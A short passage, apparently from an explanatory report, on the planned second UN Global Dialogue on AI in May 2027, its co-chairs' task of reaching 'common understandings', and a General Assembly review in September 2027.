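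These states can raise it at the next Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is harder than summarizing a discussion, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. The result will go to a review in September 2027, when the General Assembly can also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.
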